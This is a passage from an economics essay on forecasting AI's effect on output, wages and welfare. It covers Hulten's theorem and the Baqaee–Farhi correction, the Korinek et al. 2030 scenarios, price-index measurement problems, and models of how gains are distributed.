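Differences in exposure explain nearly half of the gap between the two forecasts (measured in logarithms), and differences in the share worth automating explain about a third. No single disagreement is enormous, but multiplied together they separate a gain too small to notice from one that would matter to every household. Both sets of inputs predate AI agents that could do long tasks alone. Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations also used Hulten's theorem, with a far larger saving per task.

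The exposed share describes an economy that has hardly adopted AI. Once drafting a document becomes cheap, a firm may spend less on drafting, or may order so many more documents that it spends more. An analyst who measures the share in 2024 and one who measures it in 2030 would then get different forecasts from the same formula, even if they agreed about what AI can do.

### When the shares move

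Suppose a country's workers do only two tasks, drafting documents, which takes 20% of spending, and caring for people, which takes 80%. Workers can move freely between them. If AI makes drafting A times as productive, output is multiplied by

(0.2 × A^(σ−1) + 0.8)^(1/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the tasks. When σ is below 1 the tasks are complements, so people who get cheap documents mostly want more care to go with them. When σ is above 1 they are substitutes, and people use documents in place of some of the care. When σ is exactly 1, output is multiplied by A^0.2.

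| Elasticity (σ) | Drafting's share of spending after it becomes twice as productive | Output gain if drafting is twice as productive | Output gain if drafting is ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 12.8% | 34% |
| 1 | 20% | 14.9% | 58% |
| 2 | 33% | 20.0% | 180% |

Hulten's theorem, applied in logarithms with the old share, gives the middle row's result for any elasticity. If the tasks are complements, drafting's share shrinks as drafting gets cheaper, so this calculation overstates the gain. Even if AI made drafting free, output in the first row would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to do the caring. If the tasks are substitutes, drafting's share grows and the calculation understates the gain.

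Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out a correction. If λ is the task's share of spending, then

ln(output) changes by about λ × ln A + ½ × (change in λ per unit of ln A) × (ln A)²

In the two-task economy, λ changes by λ(1 − λ)(σ − 1) per unit of ln A. When σ is 0.5, this rate is −0.08, so the second term is −0.019. The corrected gain is then 12.7%, close to the true 12.8%. When σ is 2, the corrected gain is 19.4%. An analyst who can observe the share before and after AI can get nearly the same results by using the average of the two in the simple formula, which gives 12.9% when σ is 0.5 and 20.3% when σ is 2.

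Accounting for changes in spending shares can make a large difference to an estimate. Oil's share of spending before the 1970s implies that the oil shocks of that decade cost 0.23% of world output. But the price of oil rose so much that its share grew, and Baqaee and Farhi put the loss at 0.61% after accounting for this. They also point out that electricity and Walmart each have sales of about 4% of American GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that a similar setback in either would cost the same, although losing much of the electricity supply would be worse.

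Industries tend to be complements, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. AI that improves a whole industry should therefore raise national output by less than the simple formula implies, and AI that improves one firm should raise it by more. The shortfall for industries grows over time because those that improve slowly take a growing share of spending. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this shift reduced cumulative American TFP growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014.

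The correction also depends on whether workers can change occupations. If drafters could never become carers, the gains in the first row would be 11.1% and 22% instead of 12.8% and 34%. But if AI doubled productivity in drafting and a quarter of the drafters moved to caring, withdrawing the AI would leave output 1.9% lower than if it had never arrived, until the workers moved back.

### A model with wages and unemployment

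*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, extends the task formula into a model of the whole American economy up to 2030. It reports results as differences from an imagined economy without AI, where GDP grows by 2% a year from 2024. Better ideas contribute 1.67 percentage points of that growth and a growing labour force contributes 0.33. In that economy, workers receive 60% of national income, owners of capital earn a steady 6.5% a year, and 3.8% of the labour force is unemployed.

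The path of GDP without AI is an assumption, and it matters most when AI's effect is small. If the economy without AI would have grown by 2.5% a year, its GDP in 2030 would be 3% higher than Korinek and colleagues assume. That difference is about twice AI's entire effect in their mildest scenario.

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of workers. For each scenario, the economists choose how many of the economy's tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, and how much cheaper it makes each one. They also choose how much of the work AI does alone, which shifts tasks from workers to capital, and how many new tasks appear for people. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Workers who lose cognitive jobs search for new ones, with less success outside their old field. Cognitive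 wages close only half of the gap to their new level each year.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, against the path without AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, against the path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
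| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, against the path without AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, against the path without AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations for AI, and the median answers imply results close to the substantial scenario.

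GDP rises by much more than TFP because automated tasks need equipment, so firms build up more capital. In the extreme scenario the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI.

In the extreme scenario, about 47 of every 100 people in the labour force have cognitive jobs, 41 have other jobs and 12 are looking for work. Without AI, the numbers would be about 60, 36 and 4. Electricians and nursing assistants earn a third more than they would without AI, because their labour has become scarce compared with what AI can do. Total labour income is almost the same as without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher.

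The scenario passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the income of cognitive occupations and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. In a less favourable case, AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but disrupts jobs as much as in the extreme one, and capital accumulates slowly. GDP is then 7.2% higher, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

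The model probably understates what AI could do for research. In the model, research takes the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a richer country spends more on science, but research still needs physical work that AI doesn't speed up. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. The economists leave out the possibility that AI research improves AI, and they call their estimate of AI's effect on research a likely lower bound. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic suggests the omission could matter.

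### What a third more output is worth

If people consume all the extra output, valuing the extreme scenario as a marginal project gives a gain of 32% of a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, the true gain is ln 1.32, or 0.278, so the marginal method overstates it by about 15% (0.32 ÷ 0.278 = 1.15). This is the same error that Dietz and Hepburn found for large public projects. In the substantial scenario, the error is about 4%. If the value of an extra dollar falls a little faster as consumption rises, as in HM Treasury's income weights, the overstatement in the extreme scenario is about 20%.

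But people couldn't consume all of the extra output. In the model, the capital stock without AI is worth about 3.5 years of output, so 56% more capital costs about two years of output. AI adds well under one year's worth of output before 2030. Americans would therefore have to consume much less while the data centres were being built, or foreigners would have to pay for most of them.

Korinek and colleagues allow for foreign finance but don't specify how much there is. If foreigners paid for all the extra capital, replacing worn-out equipment would take about 10% of the output the country would have had without AI, and the foreign owners' return would take another 16%. Americans would then be about 6% better off instead of 32%. Full foreign financing is an extreme assumption, but it shows that treating GDP as consumption can be a much bigger mistake than ignoring the curvature of utility.

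### Price indexes and new products

These forecasts all concern real output, which statisticians calculate by dividing spending by a price index. If the index doesn't capture a fall in price, the calculation understates real output.

A price index tracks the price of the same product from year to year, so it is poorly suited to new products. ChatGPT, for example, had no price in 2021. Statisticians can record changes in its price once it is on sale, but those changes leave out what people gained when it became available. In principle, they could include that gain by starting from the lowest price at which demand would have been zero, but nobody observes that price.

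Improvements to old products, such as AI features added to software, cause a similar measurement problem. Suppose an office program goes from $100 to $115 when it gains an AI assistant that customers think is worth $15. Each customer is paying 15% more for 15% more software, but a statistician who treats the two versions as the same product will record 15% inflation and no growth.

One remedy is a hedonic index, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) builds one for AI chips by relating each chip's price to its computing performance, memory and power use, with a separate term for each year. The yearly terms show how the price of a chip with fixed features changed. A new chip that costs twice as much as an old one but does ten times as much computing, for example, is 80% cheaper per calculation.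 By this index, the price of AI hardware fell 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. The stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars.

The index is incomplete because only some chips have a public release price and the series ends before the recent surge in memory prices. A chip's speed is also a poor guide to how useful the resulting answers are.

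How much a price error matters for GDP depends on who buys the product. If consumers spent 1% of GDP on AI services, statisticians who missed a halving of the price would understate output by about 0.7% (0.01 × ln 2). If businesses buy the same services to make other things, the error mostly cancels out. The AI company's output is understated, but so are its customers' inputs, which makes the customers' productivity look too high. Both GDP and the scenarios also leave out most of the consumer surplus from chatbots.

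### What the productivity figures show so far

Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS says the data are too limited to show whether the faster growth is the first return on AI, as some people believe.

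Carollo and colleagues also doubt that AI explains much of the increase. They find that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that the increase mostly began before generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though the economists expect large and lasting effects eventually. Federal Reserve staff similarly wrote in a July note that share prices respond strongly to news about AI, while output and jobs data show few signs of a broad transformation.

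Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those. Under the task formula, at the savings they assume, AI would have raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.4% in total. The faster growth in output per hour since 2022 adds up to roughly 4%. AI would then account for about a tenth of that, or somewhat more, because output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment. The estimate of affected tasks is deliberately conservative and uses data from late 2025, so AI's contribution today could be larger.

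An effect of this size is very hard to detect in national figures. An analyst would have to know what growth would have been without AI to within about a tenth of a percentage point a year, and growth has varied by far more than that for other reasons. The three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so weak growth figures today are not good evidence against the extreme scenario.

### Four numbers or forty-four equations

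The best argument for the simple formula is that people can see what they disagree about. A reader who thinks AI is worth using on 50% of exposed tasks instead of 23% can change that number and get a new forecast without knowing how fast wages adjust or how long laid-off workers take to find jobs. The formula also gives results close to the full model's when the inputs are the same. For the extreme scenario, it gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, compared with 13.4% from Korinek and colleagues' 44-equation model. Switching between Acemoglu's inputs and Aghion and Bunel's, by contrast, changes the forecast tenfold.

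The two results are close partly because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. If tasks replaced each other easily, with an elasticity of 2, the model's equation for TFP would give a gain of about 22% in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and Cunningham's guess would put the elasticity above 1.

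The formula is a much weaker guide to whether a country is better off. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows that when a country imports its AI from a company with market power, national welfare can fall even when the formula shows a gain. Suppose a worker does a task for $100, and AI could do it for $30. The formula counts a saving of $70. But if the only supplier charges $95, a firm that switches saves $5 and the other $65 goes abroad as profit. If the displaced worker then produces only $90 worth of goods elsewhere, the country pays out $95 and gets back $90, so it is $5 worse off. The firm still switches because it ignores what happens to the worker.

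Other models track how the gains are divided among workers. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) assume that AI is built by people, including engineers whom other industries also want to hire. If AI can do an hour of someone's work for $20, no employer will pay that person more than $20 for it, so the wages of replaceable workers fall as AI improves, even though output rises. The engineers' pay grows faster than GDP. Jackson and Kanik calculate that a tax on the engineers could keep replaceable workers at their old standard of living. The tax rate would rise at first and later fall, because the gains eventually grow faster than the losses.

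More detailed models can also identify cases where using more AI lowers output. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that AI and skilled labour are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89. In their model, halving the price of AI raises output by about 1%. Doubling the weight of AI in production, as when executives tell everyone to use it, lowers output by 1.9%, because firms come to depend more on a scarce input. The two changes together leave output roughly unchanged, although their separate effects add up to a fall.

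Many of the inputs to these models are guesses. Korinek and colleagues can't precisely estimate how easily displaced workers will change occupation, because AI has not yet displaced many. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages end up 42% below the path without AI if they adjust immediately, with 2.6% of cognitive workers unemployed. If they adjust very slowly, they end up 3% above that path, with 24% unemployed. The supply of capital matters as much. The average wage is 9% lower than without AI if the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns, and 30% higher if firms can get any amount of capital at the usual return.
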